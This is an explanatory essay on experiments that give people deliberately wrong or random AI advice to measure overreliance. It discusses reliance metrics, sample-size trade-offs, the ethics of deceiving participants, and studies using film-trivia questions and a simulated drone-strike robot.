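# Deliberately Wrong AI Advisors in Experiments on Human Reliance, and What the Results Say About Accurate Systems

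## What reliance experiments measure and how an advisor is made wrong

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A doctor who adopts a system's mistaken diagnosis overrelies on it, and so does a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Psychologists and computer scientists study both in experiments where people answer questions with an AI system's help. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can tell which advice people should have accepted.

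In reliance experiments, participants see answers from an advisor, a real or simulated AI system, and may accept or reject them. The experiments need some of those answers to be wrong, but the systems people use are usually right. Researchers therefore often build an advisor that errs far more often, in some studies on every question. People then cite the results in arguments about much more accurate systems, including frontier systems, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Whether the results support those arguments depends on what the experiments measure and how the advisor was made wrong.

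### One trial

The standard design, the judge-advisor experiment, comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. A "judge" has to make a decision, and an "advisor" offers a recommendation that the judge is free to ignore. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of studies with an AI as the advisor to around 2020.

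Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical version. Participants read a hotel review, decided whether it was genuine or fake, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the advisor's prediction, in some cases with the most influential words highlighted, and kept or changed their first answer. Each person did this for sixteen reviews and earned 12 cents per correct decision. Nobody told them the correct answer after any of the sixteen reviews, so they could not be sure when the advisor had been wrong. Other studies add steps. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants also had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read its explanation.

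Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collect a person's own answer before showing the advice, and 4 show the question and the advice together (a few do both). Without that first answer, researchers don't know what the person would have done alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add that it lets researchers compute how well an ideal combination of the person's information and the advisor's would have performed. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions include no independent first attempt, and that people may anchor on a guess once they have made it. If they do, experiments that collect a first answer will find that people accept less advice, good and bad, than they would if they consulted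 the AI first.

### Four outcomes and two rates

In every design, the participant accepts or rejects advice that is right or wrong, so a trial has four possible outcomes. Here are invented counts for a study of 1,000 trials in which the advisor is right 700 times, so its accuracy, *a*, is 0.7.

| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepts | 560 | 120 |
| Participant rejects | 140 | 180 |
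| Total | 700 | 300 |

The overreliance rate is the share of the advisor's wrong answers that participants accept, here 120 of 300, or 40%. The underreliance rate is the share of its correct answers that they reject, here 140 of 700, or 20%. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which participants did in the other 740 trials.

None of these figures is the share of *all* trials that ended with a wrong answer accepted. That was 120 of 1,000, or 12%, and it follows from a product:

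wrong answers accepted, as a share of all trials = (1 − *a*) × overreliance rate

Suppose people still accept 40% of wrong answers when the advisor improves to 95% accuracy. The advisor now makes 50 errors in 1,000 trials and participants accept 20 of them, so they are misled in 2% of trials. With an advisor that is always wrong, the same behaviour would produce 400 accepted errors. A headline like "people followed bad AI advice 40% of the time" could therefore describe people who are misled often or rarely, depending on how often the advisor was wrong.

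Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this dependence with an advisor that is right 70% of the time and a person who accepts 70% of its answers but cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the person accepts 49 right ones and 21 wrong ones, and rejects 21 right ones and 9 wrong ones. On yes/no questions that gives 58 correct decisions, compared with 70 if they had accepted every answer. The paper uses "over-reliance" differently, to mean accepting a larger share of the advice than the advisor gets right. By that standard the person does not overrely, although their overreliance rate, in the sense of the share of wrong answers accepted, is 70%.

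Reporting the table's two columns separately also matters for judging remedies. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

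### Disagreement, switching and weight of advice

The table counts advice as accepted even when the participant had already reached the same answer, such as judging a review fake before seeing the advisor agree. Suppose that in 80 of the 300 wrong-advice trials, participants had already given the advisor's wrong answer and kept it. Then the advisor changed minds in only 40 of the remaining 220 trials, or 18%, compared with 40% when all accepted advice is counted.

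For this reason some studies count only trials where the person and the advisor disagree at first. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) does so because the other trials do not clearly show reliance. Schemmer and colleagues use the same restriction in two measures. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that people keep when given wrong advice, and relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that they give up for correct advice. Without explanations, their participants scored 72% on the first and 30% on the second, which means they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 28% of the cases where they could have and passed up a correction in 70%. Their first answers were right only 55.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Underreliance was the larger problem, and an experiment that reported only overreliance would have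 missed it.

A rate based on disagreements can still mislead, depending on its denominator. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for overreliance that divides the number of times people abandoned a right answer for a wrong one by *all* trials with initial disagreement, including those where the advice was correct. If the invented study had another 220 disagreements in which the advice was correct, the rate would be 40 out of 440, or 9%. This rate would also tend to fall as the advisor became more accurate, even if people responded to wrong advice in the same way. The same trials have now produced figures of 40%, 18%, 12% and 9%, all defensible, because each measures something slightly different.

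Two further measures leave correctness out altogether. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, define the agreement fraction as the share of final answers that match the advisor's, and the switch fraction, or switching rate, as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the advisor's answer. If 80 of the 220 disagreements with correct advice also ended in a switch, the invented study has a switching rate of 120 in 440, or 27%. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

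weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advisor's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees an advisor say 160 and settles on 130 has moved halfway to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Whether a high weight is good or bad depends on whether 160 was closer to the truth than 100.

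All of these measure behaviour. Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the advisor, but trust is an attitude, and people can follow advice they distrust because they have nothing better to go on. The behavioural measures also don't fit every use of AI. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a long conversation with a chatbot has no clear moment of acceptance, because a user may be persuaded by the chatbot's argument and still reject its recommendation, or copy half of a partly correct answer.

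### Where the wrong answers come from

A natural error is a wrong answer that a model gave without anyone making it do so. A planted error is one that the researchers wrote, prompted or assigned, whatever a model would have said. In 7 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, there was no working AI behind the advice at all. Researchers have six main ways of getting an advisor to be wrong:

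- They can sample natural errors. Schemmer and colleagues trained a classifier that was right on 86% of hotel reviews, then picked eight reviews that it had classified correctly and eight that it had not. The mistakes were real, but their frequency was not.
- They can choose questions that a model fails. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, list a field experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with AI on tasks inside and outside its range of competence.
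- They can use a weak model, one that errs often on ordinary questions. How low accuracy can go is clear from the lie-detection experiment *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), which had AI accuracy rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, the middle one being the closest to random guessing.
- They can plant errors at a fixed rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.
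- They can give random answers. A program that draws one of four options by lot will be right about a quarter of the time, with no relation between its errors and the difficulty of the question.
- They can build an adversarial advisor, which has instructions to argue for a wrong answer as persuasively as it can. A language model might receive the task of defending option C when B is correct, and produce a fluent argument with an invented statistic in it.

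These differ in how often the advisor errs, what its errors look like, and whether it is instructed to mislead. A random answer may be obviously absurd, while a language model's natural error can come in the same confident prose as a correct answer. The three properties can vary independently, so they don't form a single scale from mild to severe. For example, an adversarial advisor could lie once in fifty questions, while one meant to help could be wrong on half of them.

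How much a person can do about an advisor's errors depends on what the errors look like. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern to find. If nothing distinguishes an advisor's errors from its correct answers, and it is right more often than the person, the best policy is to accept all its advice. The overreliance rate will then be 100%, but it would be odd to call this a failure of judgement. A high rate therefore means something different in a study with blatant errors than in one with undetectable errors. Researchers who plant errors control how detectable they are, but are also responsible for whether they resemble those of any real system.

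### What participants know about the advisor's accuracy

An advisor's accuracy is how correct its answers in the study are. People respond to what they know or believe about that accuracy, which can come from several sources. Stated accuracy is the figure the researchers give them. Experienced accuracy is how well they see the advisor perform during the study. Expected accuracy is what they believed before the study began, perhaps from years of using other systems.

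Yin and colleagues separated the effect of a model's stated accuracy from that of the accuracy people experienced. Nearly 2,000 people predicted the outcomes of forty speed dates with a model's help. Each group read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, or read no accuracy figure. All groups saw the same predictions and learned halfway through that the model had been right on 80% of the first twenty dates. The stated figures were in a sense true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made the same predictions on the forty dates. People followed the advice more when the stated accuracy was high, but the effect shrank once they had seen the 80% figure.

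In the hotel review study, the classifier was 86% accurate in general but 50% accurate on the sixteen reviews used, and participants were told neither figure. They received no feedback on those reviews and had little skill at the task, so they could not easily notice that half the advice was wrong. Much of their behaviour may have reflected the accuracy they expected from the classifier, which the researchers could not assign and did not report.

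Some researchers measure beliefs directly. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect gauge of trust. But people's behaviour does not always match their beliefs. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that the confidence a model displayed changed what people believed about its accuracy, while its stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect on whether they followed it.

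### From one advisor to another

Internal validity is the extent to which a study supports its conclusion about cause and effect among its own participants. External validity is the extent to which its results hold for other people, systems, tasks and settings. The mammogram experiment has strong internal validity. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong, and because the same readers also saw correct suggestions, it is hard to attribute the drop to anything but the advice. Yet *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these percentages to clinics, partly because the experiment did not involve a deployed product.

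The overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept, may depend on the advisor's accuracy, *a*, and on what people have heard, seen and come to expect. People who have caught an advisor in several mistakes may start to check it, and people who have seen it succeed for months may stop. If the rate were 40% at every level of accuracy, an experiment with 300 errors could easily measure it, and the result would also apply to an advisor with 10 errors in 1,000 answers, whose users would accept 4 of them. Because the rate may vary, it is unclear how much behaviour toward a faulty advisor reveals about behaviour toward an accurate one.

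## The case for making the advisor wrong

Researchers build faulty advisors partly for a practical reason, which is that people can overrely only on wrong answers and an accurate advisor gives few of them. They also argue that bad advice reveals features of people's reasoning that would not show up with good advice, however many people took part.

### Fewer participants

Suppose participants each answer 30 questions with an advisor that is right 97% of the time and whose errors fall at random. The average participant sees 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 errors. About 40% of participants (0.97^30) see none, so they contribute nothing to an estimate of the overreliance rate. With an advisor that is right half the time, the average participant sees 15 errors.

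If the true overreliance rate is *p*, and researchers want their estimate to fall within a margin *d* of it 95% of the time, they need roughly this many wrong answers:

wrong answers needed = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 246 observations of advisor errors (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025). The study needs 274 participants if each sees an average of 0.9 errors, but 17 if each sees 15, about one-sixteenth as many.

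The formula treats the 246 responses as independent, but some people gave more than one. Someone who trusts AI may accept nearly every wrong answer and a sceptic hardly any, so a second response from the same person adds less information than a first response from someone new. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found that participants with more trust in AI were more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

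Statisticians correct for this with a multiplier called the design effect. For each wrong answer that a participant sees, the other 29 questions will contain 29 × (1 − *a*) more on average, where *a* is the advisor's accuracy. If *r* is the correlation between one person's responses to different wrong answers, then:

design effect = 1 + *r* × 29 × (1 − *a*)

If the correlation is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect at 97% accuracy is 1 + 0.3 × 0.87 = 1.26, and the study needs 246 × 1.26 / 0.9, or about 345 participants. At 50% accuracy the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 14.5 = 5.35, and the study needs 246 × 5.35 / 15, or about 88. The saving falls from sixteenfold to fourfold. With a correlation of 0.5 it would be about threefold.

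| Advisor accuracy | Average errors met in 30 questions | Participants needed if responses are unrelated | Participants needed if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.9 | 274 | 345 |
| 90% | 3 | 82 | 154 |
| 80% | 6 | 41 | 113 |
| 50% | 15 | 17 | 88 |
| 0% | 30 | 9 | 80 |

Most of the reduction in sample size comes from the first few extra errors. Lowering accuracy from 97% to 80% reduces the number of participants needed by 232, while going from 50% to zero reduces it by only 8 more. A smaller sample is therefore a good reason to use an advisor that errs on a fifth of the questions, but it hardly justifies one that always errs. Researchers who control the errors can instead give every participant exactly one wrong answer in 30. The advisor is then 96.7% accurate, everyone contributes a single response to wrong advice, and 246 participants are enough.

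Samples of this size are feasible. Shaw and Nave's three experiments had 1,372 participants in total. Researchers have more reason to make the advisor wrong often when they compare two versions of it, for example one with a warning label and one without. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in overreliance from 80% to 75%, they need about 1,100 wrong answers from the advisor in each group. With the same correlation of 0.3, that requires about 1,500 people per group if the advisor is 97% accurate and 390 if it is 50% accurate.

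But a smaller study is a good substitute only if it measures the same thing as the larger one. If people accept 80% of an accurate advisor's errors and 60% of a poor one's, 88 participants with the poor advisor will produce a fairly precise estimate of 60%. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 80%.

### Sensible deference

An accurate advisor makes people's reliance hard to interpret, however many participants a study has. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that following AI advice is usually rational. A person who accepts a correct answer may have weighed it carefully or copied it without thinking, and the result is the same. If the advisor is nearly always right, copying looks like the better policy because it saves time. Researchers can tell these two people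 apart only when the advice is wrong, because the careful one may notice the error. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore chose questions about visual details in films that their language model almost always got wrong. They reason that if people still defer to the model, this can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

This reasoning is flawed because participants don't know that the tool is unreliable. Whether a decision was sensible depends on the information the person had at the time, so accepting a wrong answer from a trusted source can be as reasonable as accepting a right one.

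Suppose a participant gets a certain kind of yes/no question right 60% of the time. From long experience with similar systems, she believes the advisor is right 95% of the time, and it disagrees with her on one of these questions. Exactly one of them must be right. If their errors are independent, the chance that the advisor is right and she is wrong is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Given that they disagree, the advisor is right with probability 0.38 / 0.41, or 93%, so she should switch. If the researchers planted an error on that question, she will end up wrong, and they will count her as uncritical if they equate accepting wrong advice with uncritical acceptance.

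Wrong advice separates careless participants from careful ones only if they have some way to catch it, such as their own knowledge, a flaw in the advisor's explanation or a record of earlier mistakes. Shaw and Nave's questions meet this condition better than most. They come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but a participant who gets that answer from an AI can check it with simple arithmetic and find that the ball costs 5 cents.

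Even so, it is hard to tell from an accepted answer how much the person scrutinized it. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, and they concede that deferring to a statistically superior system can be "adaptive or even optimal". In their pooled analysis, they count it as surrender whenever a participant consulted the AI and followed its wrong answer. That would include someone who tried to check the arithmetic and made the same mistake.

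Comparing how often people follow right and wrong advice gives better evidence of scrutiny than the overreliance rate alone. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who consulted the AI followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. People who copied every answer would have shown no gap, so the 13-point difference means that some participants could sometimes tell right advice from wrong. Participants still followed most of the wrong advice, although the questions were checkable. This comparison requires right and wrong advice on equally difficult questions, which a model's natural errors are unlikely to provide.

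### Separating bad advice from hard questions

Models tend to fail on obscure or difficult questions, and people often do too. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three often answered correctly but failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

An invented example shows the problem this causes. Of 100 questions, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. People working alone get 80% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones. A model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 50% of the hard ones, so it misses 4 easy questions and 10 hard ones. People working alone would score 74% on the 86 questions the model gets right and 44% on the 14 it gets wrong. This 30-point gap exists before anyone has seen any advice, so a researcher would be mistaken to blame all of it on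 the model's bad advice.

For each puzzle, Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make a chatbot based on GPT-4o give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale either way. Because chance decided which participants got good or bad advice on the same puzzle, any difference in how well the two groups solved it, beyond chance, must come from the advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gave participants in the control group an AI's help with eight decisions and switched its recommendation to the other option on two of them, chosen at random.

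Researchers can use the same method to separate other factors that normally occur together. A well-designed system is wrong mostly when its certainty is low, so people rarely see a confident error in ordinary use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a fact-checking experiment that showed each participant both correct and incorrect verdicts, at both high and low certainty. Because each participant saw all four combinations, the researchers can separate the effect of a wrong verdict from that of a low-certainty one.

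However, randomisation also removes the natural concentration of errors on hard questions. Suppose that people in the invented example accept 20% of wrong answers on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. With the model's natural errors, 4 on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, the overreliance rate is (0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 10) / 14, or 56%. If researchers scatter the same 14 errors at random, on average 11.2 land on easy questions and 2.8 on hard ones, and the rate drops to 30%, even though people treat each kind of question the same way as before. The randomised study is therefore better at isolating the effect of bad advice but worse at estimating how often people would accept this model's mistakes.

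Researchers can partly fix this by reporting the 20% and the 70% separately. Anyone who knows where a model's natural errors fall can then weight the two figures accordingly and recover the 56%. But this works only if people respond to a planted error on a hard question as they would to a natural one.

### What can happen and how often it does

The objections so far assume that an experiment should yield a number that holds outside the laboratory. In a 1983 article in *American Psychologist*, Douglas Mook argued that critics who call a study artificial often wrongly assume that it was meant to predict the real world. Many studies instead test a theory's prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory, or show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. Mook argued that an unrealistic setting is no defect in such studies, and that a preoccupation with external validity leads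 people to dismiss good research.

Experiments with faulty advisors fit this defence well when they test a theory. For example, the theory that people check an AI's answer whenever they can and have money at stake predicts that participants who earn a bonus for accuracy will reject simple arithmetic mistakes. If many of them accept the mistakes, that is evidence against the theory, regardless of how often commercial systems make such mistakes.

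The defence is weaker for studies that show only that overreliance can occur, because real cases already show that. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up. Researchers also seldom limit themselves to claiming that overreliance is possible. Marcoccia and colleagues write that they wanted to isolate an effect, and they list usually-correct advice as an untested case. Yet they also suggest that people's readiness to admit ignorance could be one of the first things lost as AI answers spread. That is a forecast about ordinary use, so it needs the external validity that Mook's argument allows a study to do without.

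Mook also held that when researchers do generalise, an artificial setting can strengthen their case. Applied to AI advice, the argument is that an advisor that makes many errors gives people many chances to become suspicious. If they still accept its answers, they should be at least as accepting of an advisor that seldom gives them cause for doubt.

This is the most useful form of the argument for anyone interested in accurate systems, but it depends on whether each artificial feature of an experiment raises or lowers acceptance of the advice. Frequent errors lower acceptance only if participants can spot them. Other features may raise it, since a wrong answer costs participants a few cents at most and they may assume that a university wouldn't supply a useless tool. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* quotes the psychologist Neisser's warning that an experimental situation "may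 differ from the everyday world in crucial ways". Because several of these differences affect acceptance in opposite directions, a high acceptance rate for a bad advisor doesn't guarantee a higher rate for a good one.

### Lost trust and unrealistic mistakes

Participants who notice frequent mistakes may conclude that the advisor is bad and stop following it. If they do, the study will understate how often they would accept errors from a system they trusted. Researchers can slow this down by withholding feedback. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* did so, and argues that this also mirrors professional life, where people often learn late or never whether a decision was correct. But participants can still catch errors through their own knowledge, and those who know the most will catch the most. Responses to the first wrong answer are the least affected, because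 no earlier mistake has put participants off.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies with planted errors to test whether people's reliance on an AI depends on whether it is correct. In the same paper, they argue that more capable models' mistakes are harder to detect because the output around them is more convincing. If so, errors that researchers write themselves or take from an older model may be too easy to catch. Planted errors can also be too hard to catch, because Shaw and Nave's chatbot always erred by giving the answer people find most tempting, and a real model's mistakes would often be less tempting. The overreliance rate for planted errors may therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones, and researchers cannot tell which without comparing them directly.

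One compromise is to show participants wrong answers that a model actually gave earlier. Marcoccia and colleagues did this in four of their five experiments. The wording of these errors is real, but the researchers still decide how often they appear and on which questions.

### Deceiving participants

Participants in an experiment with an "AI assistant" will probably assume that it is meant to help. If the researchers have instructed it to give wrong answers, they have let the participants believe something false. Psychologists have long used deception, but experimental economists have a strong norm against it, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider studies that use it.

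In *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021) give the reasons for the norm against deceiving participants. Deception may simply be unethical, and it may also harm the data. Participants who suspect a trick may respond to the suspicion instead of the task, and people whom one researcher has deceived may disbelieve the next. In reliance research, participants who suspect planted errors would check the advice more carefully than they do at home, so the study would underestimate overreliance. Such suspicion is already common. Charness and colleagues surveyed 445 students who had taken part in economics experiments, and 73% did not know that their laboratory had a rule against deception. Many thought that deception was normal practice.

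The evidence that deception spoils later experiments is mixed. In *The Costs of Deception*, Ortmann and Hertwig (2001) reviewed psychology research and found that people who have been deceived become suspicious, which probably affects the decisions of a fair number of them. They found little sign that the damage spreads through a researcher's or laboratory's reputation, but still thought economists were right to keep their ban on deception. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, researchers deceived some participants, told them so and tracked their later behaviour. Charness and colleagues report that the deceived participants differed from the others in who came back for later experiments and, to some extent, in how they behaved there. A similar study by Barrera and Simpson found that deception changed people's beliefs about whether researchers deceive, but not their behaviour.

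How deceptive a faulty advisor is depends on what the researchers say about it. Economists commonly distinguish false statements from omissions. Telling participants that an advisor is 95% accurate when half its answers in the study are wrong is a false statement, and so is presenting invented suggestions as the output of an AI product. Introducing a chatbot without mentioning its hidden instructions is closer to an omission, which many economists tolerate. Hersch argues in *Experimental Economics’ Inconsistent Ban on Deception* that the distinction does not justify this tolerance, because people who discover a misleading omission have as much reason to distrust the next researcher as people who discover a lie.

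Charness and colleagues also surveyed 788 researchers, and for several borderline practices about half thought them mostly appropriate if there was no other good way to answer the question. They cite four conditions that the economist Cooper proposed for acceptable deception:

- It does participants no more harm than an ordinary economics experiment would.
- The study would be prohibitively difficult without it.
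- The researchers tell participants about it afterwards.
- The study is valuable enough to justify the cost.

Experiments with puzzles or film trivia easily meet the condition about harm. It is harder to meet with medical or financial questions, because a participant could leave believing a persuasive falsehood, so the debriefing has to correct the wrong answers as well as disclose the deception. Shaw and Nave obtained informed consent, debriefed everyone and had the approval of their university's ethics board. But a consent form that warned of deliberately wrong answers would put participants on their guard, so researchers who want natural behaviour have to leave out something a participant might object to.

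The condition about difficulty is the most open to dispute, because there are honest alternatives. A study that needs 345 participants instead of 88 is more expensive, but not prohibitively so. The speed-dating experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, for example, varied the stated accuracy without giving anyone a false figure. Researchers can also assure every participant that a study involves no deception, as they did in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), where participants discussed with ChatGPT or another person how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. That assurance was easy to give because the question had no correct answer, so the researchers didn't need wrong advice.

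If researchers told participants that half the advice was wrong, participants would treat the advisor accordingly, and the researchers would learn how people use a tool they know to be bad, which few would choose to use. Participants who expect good advice behave, at least at first, much as they would toward a good advisor. Misleading them is ethically awkward, but it lets researchers use these experiments to learn about accurate systems.

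## Experiments with an advisor that is almost always wrong or answers at random

In experiments with film trivia and simulated drone strikes, the advisor is wrong on nearly every question or answers at random. A virtual-reality evacuation study comes close, with a robot that gets lost twice and then leads people into danger. Many participants in each experiment followed the bad advice, but the experiments differed greatly in how much chance participants had to notice that it was bad.

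### Film questions that the model nearly always failed

Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether access to AI changes people's willingness to say "I don't know". In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They expected such minor details to be largely missing from the online text that language models learn from. Participants could decline to answer. Some worked alone, and others had advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong.

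These errors were natural, but the researchers had picked the questions to produce them. In Study 1a the model answered live and failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The later studies therefore showed participants one of three recorded wrong answers that the model had given to the same question in Study 1a.

Participants never saw the model's name. Marcoccia and colleagues do not report telling them how accurate it was or giving them feedback after their answers. People who could ask for advice did so on about five of the six questions, so they typically saw about five errors and had little except their own memory of the films to check the advice against.

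| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice always shown) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
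| 4 (advice always shown) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every comparison, people with AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". The largest fall was in Study 1b, from 44% of questions to 3%. They also got fewer questions right. Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.

In the unpaid groups in Study 3, people without AI got 28% of questions right, declined to answer 32% and got the other 40% wrong. Those with AI got 11% right, declined 2% and got 87% wrong. Wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points, of which 30 correspond to fewer admissions of ignorance and 17 to fewer correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that filling gaps in people's knowledge can't explain the loss of correct answers. Some participants must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

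It is harder to explain why people stopped declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the AI, that seeing an answer on the screen may have made it easier to commit, or that the AI's fluency may have suppressed the doubt that would otherwise make people pause. Another possibility is that some of those who declined may not have wanted to make the effort, since blank answers and random typing were also counted as "I don't know", and copying an answer takes little more effort than leaving a blank.

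The comparison group also had no advice, so the experiments show that people decline to answer less often when they are given an answer, but not whether its source matters. The researchers could have checked whether AI has a special effect by showing another group the same wrong answers from a stranger or a film website.

In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, people working alone averaged 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they got right. People with AI averaged 75.9 but got only 10% right. Their confidence is roughly what one would expect if they thought the AI was right three times out of four. That would be a reasonable guess about a chatbot in 2026, but it was far too high for this one on these questions.

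### Payments and unrequested advice

Participants in the unpaid groups lost no money for wrong answers, so they had no reason to hold back a doubtful one. In Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues paid half of the participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither paid nor charged them for answering "I don't know". They predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect.

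Payment did make people decline more often in Study 3, but by similar amounts with AI (from 2% to 8%) and without it (from 32% to 41%), so paid participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it. The predicted weakening of AI's effect did not appear in any of the three studies.

In Study 3, the paid group with AI got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, losing an average of about 36 cents over six questions. The group without AI lost about 3 cents. The basic fee for taking part was 30 pence. Answering was still sensible for anyone who trusted the advice, because under the payment rule people gain on average by answering whenever their chance of being right is above one half. Someone who thinks the AI is right three times out of four would expect to gain 5 cents per question by copying it. Payment gives people a reason to use what they know, but no information about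 how accurate the advisor is.

Payment did make people with AI more accurate. Their correct answers rose from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 11% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. One reason is that they asked for advice less often, on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3. But accuracy also rose in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, so some people must have read the advice and rejected it.

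The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so paid participants may have searched the web. But if many had, payment should also have helped the people without AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 it did not. It seems more likely that money made people more willing to use what they already knew. Some of the acceptance in the unpaid groups therefore came from a lack of effort, which people could correct when they had a reason to.

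The automatic advice in Study 4 resembles the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Among unpaid participants, it cut "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1%, about as much as advice on request did in Study 3. People therefore don't need to seek out an AI's answer to be affected by it. Unpaid participants with AI also answered correctly least often in this study, 7% of the time compared with 10% and 11% in the others, but the difference is small and the comparison is between separate experiments.

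Participants with a stronger model would have received much better advice. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five of the six questions, judged by the researchers' answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for three, and for another it said that the detail in question, the figurehead of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, varies from album to album. The researchers did not test advice that is usually correct, but they expect a similar effect in any field where an AI readily gives confident answers. When those answers are right, however, people are better off giving them than declining to answer.

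### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied advice that was random instead of reliably wrong. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. At each of twelve destinations, they saw eight aerial photographs in succession for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. They answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

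To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. The robot told participants that it was programmed to process this kind of image but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. In fact, it couldn't process images. It agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether that answer was correct.

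With only two possible answers, such a robot is right half the time on average, however good the participant is. Each participant therefore received about six wrong opinions in twelve trials. Participants were not told during the task whether any answer was correct.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 students, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67.3%. When the robot agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer. Decisions about whether to fire followed the same pattern, with reversals in 61.9% of disagreements among the students and 66.7% online.

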